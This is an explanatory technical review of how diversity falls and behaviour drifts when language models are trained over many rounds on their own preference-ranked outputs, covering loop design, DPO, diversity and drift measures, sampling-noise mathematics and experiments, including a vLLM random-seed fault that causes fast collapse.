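# Diversity loss and drift when models are trained repeatedly on model-generated preference data

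## The training loop and how diversity and drift are measured

A language model answers a prompt by randomly drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the model's weights. In preference training, a judge ranks several answers to the same prompt, and the weights are adjusted to make the higher-ranked ones more probable. In the original form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people did the ranking. Today a model can write the answers and the same model or another one can rank them, so a developer can repeat the procedure many times without any new human text.

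Repeated training can make a model's answers more alike, which is a loss of diversity, and can shift their average behaviour, for example towards flattery or optimism, which is drift. Researchers had reason to expect the loss of diversity from work on *model collapse*, in which models trained on generated data progressively lose the original distribution, starting with rare outputs. Drift may or may not accompany it. The size of both effects depends heavily on how experimenters set up the loop and what they discard before measuring.

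### One round

A *round* is one pass through the loop, and a *run* is a complete sequence of rounds from one starting model and one random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices). The model begins each round by writing several candidate answers to each prompt in a set, and these candidates are the *pool*. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, for instance, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 prompts that asked for five keywords for a story with a given title. They drew 100 answers to each prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters.

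The *judge* may be a person, another language model, the model itself, or a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for quality. In ordinary preference training, the best-scoring answer in the pool becomes the *chosen* one and the worst-scoring the *rejected* one, and together they form a *preference pair*. Lanchantin and colleagues, who used a public reward model called ArmoRM, altered this step to favour unusual answers. A simpler loop skips the pairing and keeps only the best answers. Training on the pairs or the kept answers then changes the model's weights. Each round ends with a measurement on prompts outside the training set, since the model might repeat memorised answers to familiar prompts.

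Some loops have no ranking step. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on a hundred examples of a trait, such as superstitious optimism ("lucky") or a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"). In each later round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, before it had the trait. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version. Nobody scores the answers for the trait during training, but the chosen answer always comes from the model that was trained on it.

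### What carries over from one round to the next

The *replace* rule trains each round only on the newest generated data, while the *accumulate* rule also keeps the data from all earlier rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared these rules, along with a compromise that samples a fixed amount of data from all rounds, over four rounds with a small model (410 million parameters). A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers. Accumulating gave the highest gold scores. The fixed-size compromise did only slightly better than replacing, so the quantity of data probably explains most of the advantage. But the data were used to train the reward model, which judges answers, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much from training directly on its own accumulated answers.

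There is a similar choice for the weights. Each round can start from the original model (*reinitialising*), so that only the data carries anything forward, or from the previous round's model (*continuing*). Roe and colleagues found that traits grew over the rounds when they continued preference training, but mostly did not when they reinitialised. Wolf and colleagues also found reinitialising to be the safest option. Their continued models did not recover from a bad second round, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

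Preference training usually includes a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, which can stay fixed or be updated during the run. Roe and colleagues used the model that each round started from as the reference. When they continued training from the previous round's model, the penalty limited how far the model moved in each round but not how far it moved in total. When they reinitialised, the reference was always the original model. Their comparison therefore changes both the starting weights and the reference, so it can't establish which of the two stops a trait from growing.

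The judge can also stay fixed or change. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model in every round on comparisons of the latest answers, because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. Retraining keeps the judge relevant to the model's current output, but it also changes the standard for judging answers. The scorer that measures drift has to stay the same throughout, even if the judge changes, or a change in the scorer will look like a change in the model. Roe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as their fixed scorer.

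### From a preference to a loss function

Training needs a rule that connects rankings with numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward (a number for how good answer $y$ is), and the left side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, since it depends only on the difference between them.

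Classic RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to raise its reward, minus a penalty for distance from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. They started from the ideal solution of the penalised problem, in which each answer's probability under the reference model grows or shrinks according to its reward, solved it for the reward, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. This gives the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which training makes as small as possible:

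$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big), \qquad h_i = \ln \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

The sum runs over all $N$ preference pairs, each with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model. The log-ratio $h = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is positive when the answer is more probable under the model in training than under the reference model. Its values for the chosen and rejected answers are $h_w$ and $h_l$. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference.

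Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2) ≈ 0.14, and the loss is 0.63, slightly below its starting value of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.4$, the same change reduces the loss to 0.45. At a small $\beta$, the model therefore has to move much further from the reference before the loss levels off. Roe and colleagues tried values from 0.025 to 0.4. Because the loss depends only on the gap between $h_w$ and $h_l$, it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

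Unlike DPO, supervised training on selected answers uses no rejected answers or reference model. Its loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, averaged over the kept answers, and is lowest when the model produces those answers in the same proportions as the training data. The DPO loss for a pair has no such minimum if the same answer always wins, because widening the gap between the two answers always lowers the loss. In practice, the number of training steps and a gradient that shrinks as the gap widens limit how far it grows. Roe and colleagues use a related contrast to explain why traits mostly faded or held steady in their supervised loops. In their account, copying loses a little of the trait each time, whereas their continued DPO training pushed the model away from the original in every round.

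### Measures of diversity

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, which the model gives 80% and 20% of the time. Two independent draws agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so they differ with probability 0.32. For any number of answers with probabilities $p_i$ the chance that two draws differ is

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

At 50/50 it is 0.5, and at 95/5 it has dropped to 0.095.

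This measure is not very sensitive to rare answers. Suppose that B has 19% and a third answer, C, has 1%. Then $D$ is 0.324, and if C disappears and B gains its share, $D$ falls to 0.320, a change too small to distinguish from noise in most experiments. *Entropy*, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, gives rare answers more weight and falls from 0.54 to 0.50 in the same case. A count of different answers falls from three to two, but it depends on the number of draws. Lanchantin and colleagues took 10,000 draws for a task in which the model invents a person, and divided the number of different first names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts different final answers to problems with checkable solutions.

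All of these require a rule for when two answers are the same. This is easy for a name or a number. Two essays are almost never identical, so counting only exact matches would put $D$ close to 1 for almost any model. Researchers instead compare pieces of text or meanings.

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words. The *distinct n-gram* ratio is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. *Self-BLEU* measures each answer's n-gram overlap with the others using BLEU, a score from machine translation; high values mean that the answers are alike. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an adjusted distinct n-gram score, self-BLEU, and an embedding similarity. Higher values mean more diversity for the first score but less for the other two.

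N-gram scores measure only how varied the wording is. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from the openly published Olmo 3 models at successive stages of training. On a story-writing task, one of the finished models used more varied wording than the base model, with an adjusted n-gram score of 0.80 compared with 0.23, but its stories were more similar in meaning, with a semantic distance of 0.20 compared with 0.54.

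That distance in meaning relies on *embeddings*: a second network turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$ the mean embedding distance is

$$D_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

With the two answers at 80% and 20%, its expected value is 0.32 × (1 − $c$), where $c$ is the cosine between A and B. This is the chance that two draws differ, 0.32, times the distance between A and B, 1 − $c$. The *Vendi score* converts the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. It equals $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the $K \times K$ matrix of pairwise cosines divided by $K$. Identical answers give 1, and $K$ unrelated answers give $K$. If A and B are unrelated,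 the 80/20 mixture gives 1.65. In the Olmo 3 models the score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 during training. Karouzos and colleagues point out that both measures use the same cosines, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Embeddings can also miss differences in opinion, because two answers to a political question can use similar language and take opposite sides. Karouzos and colleagues therefore added a classifier that checks whether one answer contradicts another. On contested questions, one of the models still contradicted itself across draws although its phrasing had converged. They could not tell whether this was real variety of opinion or incoherence. Wrong answers also add to diversity, so a model that makes fewer mistakes looks less diverse. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83% of the diversity loss remained on an instruction-following test, but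 less than 10% remained on a programming test.

The *branching factor* needs no comparison between answers. It is the effective number of plausible next tokens along a generated text:

$$B = e^{(a_1 + \dots + a_M)/M}, \qquad a_m = \frac{\ln(1/q_{m,1}) + \dots + \ln(1/q_{m,T_m})}{T_m}$$

$M$ is the number of sampled answers (five per prompt in Roe and colleagues' experiments), $T_m$ is the length of answer $m$ in tokens, and $q_{m,t}$ is the probability the model assigned to token $t$ of that answer given the preceding tokens. The average $a_m$ is larger when the answer's tokens were less probable. In their continued DPO runs, the branching factor at first rose as the trait grew, which counts against the idea that the model had settled on one stock response. It fell sharply in three runs where the text lost coherence. Because the branching factor is based on a per-token average, it is a poor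 measure of differences between whole answers. If A and B are single tokens, the 80/20 mixture has a branching factor of 1.65. If they are two fixed 100-token texts with different first tokens, the branching factor is 1.005, even though two draws are just as likely to differ as in the single-token case.

Length distorts the word-based measures as well. A long text repeats common words, so its distinct n-gram ratio is lower than that of a short text by an equally inventive writer. The adjusted version that Karouzos and colleagues used divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws, $V(1-(1-1/V)^T)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $T$ the total number of n-grams. The problem becomes serious when a diversity score decides what a model trains on. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) applied entropy-based selection to very short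 stories, and the chosen stories were about 50 words shorter, on average, than the rejected ones. When they admitted only pairs whose lengths were within five words of each other, the gap shrank to about one word. Their reward model also tended to score short texts higher, so a quality filter would not have cancelled the bias. Karouzos and colleagues found that length did not explain how their models ranked, but in a loop whose answers get shorter each round, a rising n-gram ratio is weak evidence of rising diversity.

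### Measures of drift

The most direct measure of drift is the change in a mean trait score, $\Delta_j = s(M_j) - s(M_0)$, where $M_0$ is the starting model, $M_j$ is the model after round $j$, and $s$ is the average score of a model's answers. Roe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score answers to 12 prompts per trait from 1 to 100. They used the model that already had the trait as $M_0$, and classed a run as amplifying if its score was at least 15 points above that of $M_0$ in any round from the fourth on. They chose 15 points to avoid counting scoring noise as amplification, and they acknowledge that 12 prompts cannot cover all the ways a trait might appear. The mean also doesn't measure spread, since a mean of 50 can come from answers that all score near 50 or from an even mix of very high and very low scores.

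*KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far the whole distribution has moved, with no trait in mind:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi_j(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_j(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A model that moves from 80/20 to 50/50 has a KL divergence of 0.22 from the start, and one that moves to 95/5 has 0.09. Both values are positive, even though the first model became more diverse and the second became less diverse. KL divergences are far larger for full-length answers because the logarithms add up over tokens. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, gold scores collapsed beyond roughly 200 nats.

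A third option is to average the embeddings of all answers and track how far this centre moves from its starting point. This distance can reflect changes in topic or tone that no trait score covers, but it does not show what changed. The centre also moves when the answers only become more alike. Its squared length equals the average cosine over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself, so it lies further from the origin when the answers are more similar.

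Drift and diversity loss can each occur alone. If the shares of answers A and B switch from 80/20 to 20/80, the chance that two draws differ is still 0.32, but the mean of any trait on which A and B differ has shifted substantially. If a model that gave three answers equally often, with trait scores of 0, 50 and 100, starts giving only the middle one, the mean stays at 50 but all diversity is lost.

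### Within a prompt, across prompts and between runs

Measured diversity also depends on which answers one compares. Suppose many runs start from the same model, which answers each of two prompts with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The table's "within a prompt" column gives the chance that two sampled answers to the same prompt in the same run differ. The "across prompts" column gives the chance that an answer to one prompt differs from an answer to the other in the same run. The "between runs" column gives the average gap in A's share between two runs on the same prompt.

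| State of the runs | Within a prompt | Across prompts | Between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 80% A and 20% B everywhere | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Every run settles on A for one prompt and B for the other, the same way round | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each run settles on a single answer for both prompts: A in 80% of runs, B in 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

In the last row, no run has any diversity left, but the combined answers from all the runs are still 80% A and 20% B, as they were at the start. The average drift across runs is therefore zero, even though every run has drifted.

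Real models show similar splits. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of work on output diversity, lists a case in which alignment training made separate answers to one question more alike, while each answer grew longer and covered more points of view. Results on different prompts are not independent either. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, reinforcement learning narrowed the answers to problems that the model had solved, and the narrowing spread to problems that it had not. Results also vary between runs. Roe and colleagues selected supervised experiments in which the trait had grown and ran 170 repeats from unchanged trait-bearing models, with the same settings and new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of the repeats.

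## How finite samples reduce diversity without any preference

Training a model repeatedly on its own answers reduces diversity even when no judge selects among them. Suppose a model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, trains on all of them, and starts the next round from the result. The $n$ answers are only a sample of what the model could have written, and the next model learns the proportions in that sample, including any chance differences from the previous model's proportions. Selection by a judge, covered in the next section, acts on top of this process.

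### The loss in each round

Take a model that gives answer A with probability $p = 0.8$ and answer B otherwise. Assume that training reproduces the proportions in the data exactly, which is the best possible result under the supervised loss. The number of A's among $n$ independent answers follows a binomial distribution, so the new share $p'$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/n$. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, study the loop in this form. Population geneticists call it the Wright-Fisher model and use it to follow the share of a gene variant in a population of fixed size. After one round, the expected value of $p'(1-p')$ is

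$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')] = p - \Big(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big) = p(1-p)\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)$$

Each round multiplies the expected diversity by $1-1/n$, so after $t$ rounds it is $p(1-p)(1-1/n)^t$, where $p$ is the starting share. With $n = 100$ and $p = 0.8$, a typical step is 0.04 up or down. A step up to 0.84 lowers $p(1-p)$ from 0.16 to 0.1344, and a step down to 0.76 raises it to 0.1824. The average of the two is 0.1584, a loss of 1%, even though the average share is still 0.8.

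For two answers, the chance that two draws differ, $D$, equals $2p(1-p)$, so it shrinks at the same rate. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved that the factor $(1-1/n)^t$ is exact for any number of answers.

A trait score on a continuous scale behaves in the same way. Suppose the scores follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each round refits it by maximum likelihood, meaning that it picks the mean and variance under which the sample is most probable:

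$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\hat\mu)^2$$

The points of a sample lie slightly closer, on average, to their own mean than to the true mean. Their expected mean squared distance from the true mean is $\sigma^2$, and the expected squared distance between the sample mean and the true mean is $\sigma^2/n$. The expected sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$ is the difference, $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$, so after $t$ rounds the expected variance is $\sigma_0^2(1-1/n)^t$. The table gives the expected share of the starting diversity that either model has lost.

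| Answers per round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.1% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

### Loss within runs becomes spread between runs

While the Gaussian narrows, its mean wanders. Each round moves the mean by a random step with variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance at that point. Over many runs from the same start, the variance of the mean is the sum of these steps:

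$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_t) = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\frac{\sigma_0^2}{n}\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^s = \sigma_0^2\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^t\Big]$$

This is exactly the variance that the average run has lost. For two answers, the expected share of A never changes, so the combined answers of all runs stay at 80% A, with the same total variance as at the start. That total splits into two parts:

$$p_0(1-p_0) = \mathbb{E}[p_t(1-p_t)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_t)$$

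Variance lost within runs becomes variance between runs. With 100 answers per round, 39.5% of the variance has shifted this way after 50 rounds. In the example, the chance that two answers from the same run differ falls from 0.32 to 0.19, and the standard deviation of A's share across runs grows from zero to 25 percentage points.

This spread is *random drift*. An experimenter with a single run could easily report a shift of 25 points in a trait that no part of the loop favours. Averaging over ten runs would still leave a standard error of about 8 points. Restarting from the same model with new random seeds is the direct way to find out how much of a measured drift is random.

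The average loss can also differ widely from the loss in a typical run. Suresh and colleagues estimated the Gaussian's variance with the divisor $n-1$, which removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. They proved that the variance in each run still goes to zero with probability one. The average stays constant because a shrinking number of runs have very large variances. With $n = 100$, the median run has lost about 40% of its variance after 50 rounds, while the average has lost none. With the maximum-likelihood divisor, the median run has lost about 64%, compared with an average loss of 39.5%. The exact balance between loss and spread also depends on using maximum likelihood. With the $n-1$ divisor, the variance of the mean grows by $\sigma_0^2/n$ every round, without limit. Since a few runs can largely determine an average, leaving out collapsed runs changes it, as a later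 section shows.

### Rare answers disappear first

An answer with probability $p$ is missing from a pool of $n$ independent answers with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, that is 37%. In the simple model, an answer that is missing once can never return, because its fitted probability becomes zero.

Suppose a model gives 100 different answers equally often. After one round with 100 draws, about 37 of the answers disappear, but $D$, which is not very sensitive to rare answers, falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

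Answers that occur more often in the original data tend to last longer. Suresh and colleagues showed that an answer with $\lambda$ occurrences there is still present after $k$ rounds with probability at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. After 50 rounds, an answer that occurred 100 times has at least an 86% chance of surviving, but the lower bound is only 18% for one that occurred ten times. They concluded that models close to maximum likelihood would take very many rounds to forget fairly common words.

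If the loop goes on long enough, one answer takes over completely. Seddik and colleagues call this *total collapse* and prove that answer $i$ takes over with probability $p_i$, its starting share. In the example, four out of five runs would end with only A and the fifth with only B. With 100 answers per round, their bounds put the average time to total collapse between 64 and about 3,200 rounds. Their simulations suggest this time grows roughly in proportion to $n$, and the standard approximation from population genetics gives about 100 rounds for this case.

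### Larger samples and accumulated data

Larger pools slow the loss, but a fixed size, however large, only postpones the end. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat the fitted parameter as a random walk whose steps get shorter as the sample grows. Their simplest case refits only the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. If $n$ real data points start the process and round $t$ uses $n_t$ generated ones, the variance of the mean after $T$ fits is

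$$\frac{1}{n} + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{n_t}$$

With a constant sample size, the sum of the $1/n_t$ grows without limit. If the sample doubles every round, the sum never exceeds $2/n$. More generally, Xu and colleagues found that the sample has to grow faster than linearly with the round number, and faster still if the estimates have a substantial bias. Whether the two-answer model keeps any of its diversity in the long run also depends on this sum, because the product of the factors $1-1/n_t$ stays above zero only if the sum is finite.

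Accumulating the data preserves more diversity than enlarging the newest batch, because the older samples come from models that had drifted less. Suppose every round adds $n$ answers to all the earlier ones and refits the model on the whole collection. In round $k$ the new batch makes up only $1/k$ of the data, so it moves the share of A by a step with variance $p(1-p)/(nk^2)$, and the expected diversity falls by the factor $1-1/(nk^2)$. The product of these factors converges, and with $n = 100$ the total loss never exceeds about 1.6%. A *replace* loop that drew 100 new answers in the first round, 200 in the second and so on would train on just as much data in each round, but it would lose 4.4% by round 50 and keep losing more.

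Experiments agree with this calculation in the settings tried so far. According to Xu and colleagues, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed that accumulating past data limits the test error of linear regression, and later work extended the result to a broad class of statistical models. Suresh and colleagues report that, in the same study, combining original and generated data also prevented collapse in several kinds of deep generative model. Seddik and colleagues were more cautious about a related scheme, in which each round trains on the original data plus output from only the latest model. They advised keeping the amount of generated data considerably smaller than the amount of original data.

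None of these results covers a loop with preferences. Accumulation limits sampling noise because the early data keeps the average from moving far. If a judge shifts every batch in the same direction, the batches no longer scatter around the original distribution, and this calculation does not apply.

### Experiments with language models

Early experiments showed that collapse happens in trained networks. Shumailov and colleagues named *model collapse* in 2023 and published a fuller study in *Nature* in 2024. According to Seddik and colleagues, they traced it to two errors: a finite sample cannot contain the whole distribution, and a real network cannot represent every distribution. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) notes that Shumailov and colleagues saw repeated phrases within ten rounds, while Briesch and colleagues (2023) ended with a few distinct strings. Guo and colleagues (2024) found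 that the variety of words declined more gradually.

In such an experiment, $n$ is harder to identify. Seddik and colleagues' proof treats every context separately, so $n$ is the number of samples for one context, which may be tiny. A real network shares its weights among all contexts and never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so an answer missing from one pool can come back. The equations describe the mechanism but cannot be used to predict how fast a particular model will collapse.

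Sampling settings cause a separate loss of diversity that doesn't depend on sample size. Many experimenters sample at a *temperature* below 1, which makes probable tokens more probable. At a temperature of 0.7, a model that assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to two single-token answers produces them about 88% and 12% of the time. Training on infinitely many such answers would teach the model the new proportions, and sampling at the same temperature in the next round would skew them further.

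Self-training can harm a model even when the sample is large. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose original training data is public. In each of three rounds, they generated a billion tokens with the current model and continued its pre-training on them. The prompts were either empty or 3 or 64 tokens from the original corpus. The average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one. Perplexity on the original corpus (the effective number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better) mostly rose, although for the larger model with empty prompts it fell from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round before rising.

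Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because each round used a billion tokens. A control run on a billion tokens from OLMo-2's second-stage training corpus raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's unchanged, so the training procedure did not cause the drop either. Nakamura and colleagues measured the diversity of each generated corpus by embedding distance and found no consistent relation to the test scores, so a fall in scores is not a substitute for measuring diversity. They suspect that lower text quality caused the drop, since GPT-4o chose the original corpora over the generated text in most comparisons, and by a growing margin in later rounds.

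In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) tracked 17 features of language in five models over eleven generations, counting the original model as the first. The models ranged from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to one with 2.8 billion. Each round trained the previous model on 3,000 of its own texts. In GPT-2's output, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more frequent, hedges 44% and em-dashes 29%. Question marks fell by 92%, and parentheses, passives and subjunctives each fell by more than half. But average sentence-tree depth, a common measure of complexity, rose by 45%.

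Liu argues that features requiring more nested grammatical relations decay faster. Across all five models, this structural depth had a correlation of 0.54 with the rate of decay, compared with 0.23 for a feature's initial frequency. The more detailed results give weaker support for depth as the cause. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant. Exclamation marks, which count as the shallowest kind of feature, fell by 99%, while adverbial clauses, which count as deep, rose slightly.

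Sampling noise cannot explain why many features move the same way in different models, because it leaves the expected frequency of every feature unchanged. Liu sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and cut off improbable tokens, which would favour some constructions, but reports the same pattern under plain sampling. Training itself probably contributes a bias, so even a loop without a judge can drift systematically as well as randomly.

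If the same rules hold in every round of training, it should be possible to forecast many rounds from one. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) attempt this in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, using small generative models trained on 128 examples per round, some real and some generated. They first train many independent models for one round to learn how the number of rare examples in the training set affects the number the model produces. They combine this relationship with the exact probabilities of drawing each number of rare examples to build a table of transition probabilities, which they apply six times. If the model reproduced the proportions in its data, the table would describe a Wright-Fisher process with some real data added in every round.

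The forecasts estimated the risk that a model's output of typical rare examples falls below half its original share by round six. For nine of ten learners on two-dimensional data, they missed the observed risk by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, a diffusion model whose response changed from round to round. An experiment with clothing images shows why typical examples were counted separately. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had dropped to 57% of their reference share. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for language models.

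### When the random draws repeat

The calculations so far assume that the answers in a pool are independent and that each round uses new random draws. Liu and Han found that a common way of setting the random seed breaks both assumptions, and that this alone can cause a fast collapse.

Their loop had no judge. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs at a temperature of 1, and a filter for length and repetition kept 2,100 of the continuations. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on these for one pass, so each round replaced the data and reinitialised the weights. They ran eight base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly for three rounds, and measured the share of four-word sequences that were distinct among 800 continuations. This measures diversity across prompts, since each prompt normally had one continuation.

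The fault arises in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution, divides the token's probability by that number, and outputs the token with the largest ratio. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, but a token with a very small draw has a great advantage. If $x$ is the draw of a token with probability $p$, the token wins with probability

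$$w_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

averaged over the draws of its competitors. A token with a probability of 5% wins about 38% of the time if its draw falls at the lowest 5% mark. When a user sets one seed for a whole batch, every prompt gets the same draws at the same position in the text. The lucky token then appears at that position in many unrelated continuations. Training makes it more probable, and if the next round uses the same seed, the same draw favours it again.

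Liu and Han used four seed rules to separate the two parts of this fault. The figures are the shares of distinct four-word sequences before training and after three rounds.

| Seed rule | One seed for all prompts | Same seeds every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | yes | yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Fresh | yes | no | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
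| Fixed per prompt | no | yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Independent | no | no | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Only the combination of shared and repeated draws caused the fast loss. Seven of the eight models, from five families, ended between 0.045 and 0.38 with the replayed seed. With independent seeds, all seven stayed at about 0.98 or higher. The eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, barely changed in either case.

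One example of this mechanism is the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions", which occurred in 2 of the 800 continuations that StableLM-2-1.6B wrote before any training. It occurred in 16 after one round of training, 577 after two, and all 800 after three. The phrase came from the random draws, since it occurred in neither the prompts nor the continuations that the untrained model wrote with independent seeds.

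Part of the damage was in the model's weights. When Liu and Han gave the collapsed model independent seeds, its diversity score recovered from 0.15 to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every sample still opened 46% of the new ones. Sharing a seed among only part of the batch could also reduce diversity. When 30% of the prompts used the replayed seed, the score for StableLM-3B's continuations of those prompts fell to 0.37 in three rounds, and its other continuations began to lose diversity about two rounds later.

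The fresh rule was safer than replaying because new draws every round give no phrase a lasting advantage, but it still carried some risk because all prompts share those draws. In Liu and Han's simplified model, the resulting noise for a rare token is about a thousand times that of 2,100 independent answers, so for that token the whole pool is equivalent to about two independent samples. In two of three longer runs, a single phrase eventually made up 15% and 30% of the continuations, respectively.

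Models still changed when the seeds were independent. Five of the eight drifted slowly. Their texts grew longer, and the perplexity of those texts under GPT-2 rose by a third at the least and about doubled at the most. The other three models became incoherent. By the third round, 93% of the texts from Granite-3.3-2B contained long runs of symbols, while its score for distinct sequences stayed near 1. At a temperature of 0.7, diversity fell slowly and at almost the same rate with replayed and independent seeds. With independent seeds, for example, StableLM-2-1.6B's diversity score fell from 0.991 to 0.916 in six rounds.

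This result means that the sampling software may have caused the collapses that earlier studies measured within a few rounds. Wright-Fisher sampling with 2,100 independent answers would remove only 0.14% of the diversity in three rounds, so a fast collapse needs another explanation. Liu and Han suggest checking whether one seed was used for a whole batch, whether it changed between rounds, and whether answers to different prompts share their first words unusually often. They found that the published code of *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses one seed to request 64 answers to each of 64 identical empty prompts. When they ran this request with a small stand-in model, the 4,096 answers contained only 64 distinct texts. One of the datasets released with that study has 12,531 rows but only 907 distinct texts, and three quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times.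 This dataset comes from runs that accumulated data, so the fault also affects the evidence on accumulation.

A software fault does not fully explain model collapse. The derivations above hold for independent draws, and Liu and Han saw slow change even without the shared seed. The text-generation function in Hugging Face's library, another common choice, keeps the answers in a batch independent. Liu and Han did not check whether the early collapse studies used a replayed seed, and they do not claim that the duplicates overturn the conclusions of *Collapse or Thrive*. Most of their results also rest on a single run per condition, with small models and one training recipe.

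They also did not test preference training. When a user asks vLLM for several answers to one prompt, it changes the seed for each answer, so the answers to that prompt can look varied. But the first answers to all the prompts still share the same random draws, as do the second answers and the third. Checking diversity within prompts would miss this overlap, and nobody has measured whether training on preference pairs amplifies it or cancels it out.

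## How selecting preferred outputs shifts a model

Selection by a judge moves a model towards the answers the judge prefers, unlike sampling noise, which moves it in no particular direction. In the simplest training loop with a judge, the judge's standard stays fixed and the model learns by supervised training on the answers the judge picks. Even a mild preference can have a large effect over repeated rounds, because each new model generates the candidates for the next selection.

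### Reweighting by reward

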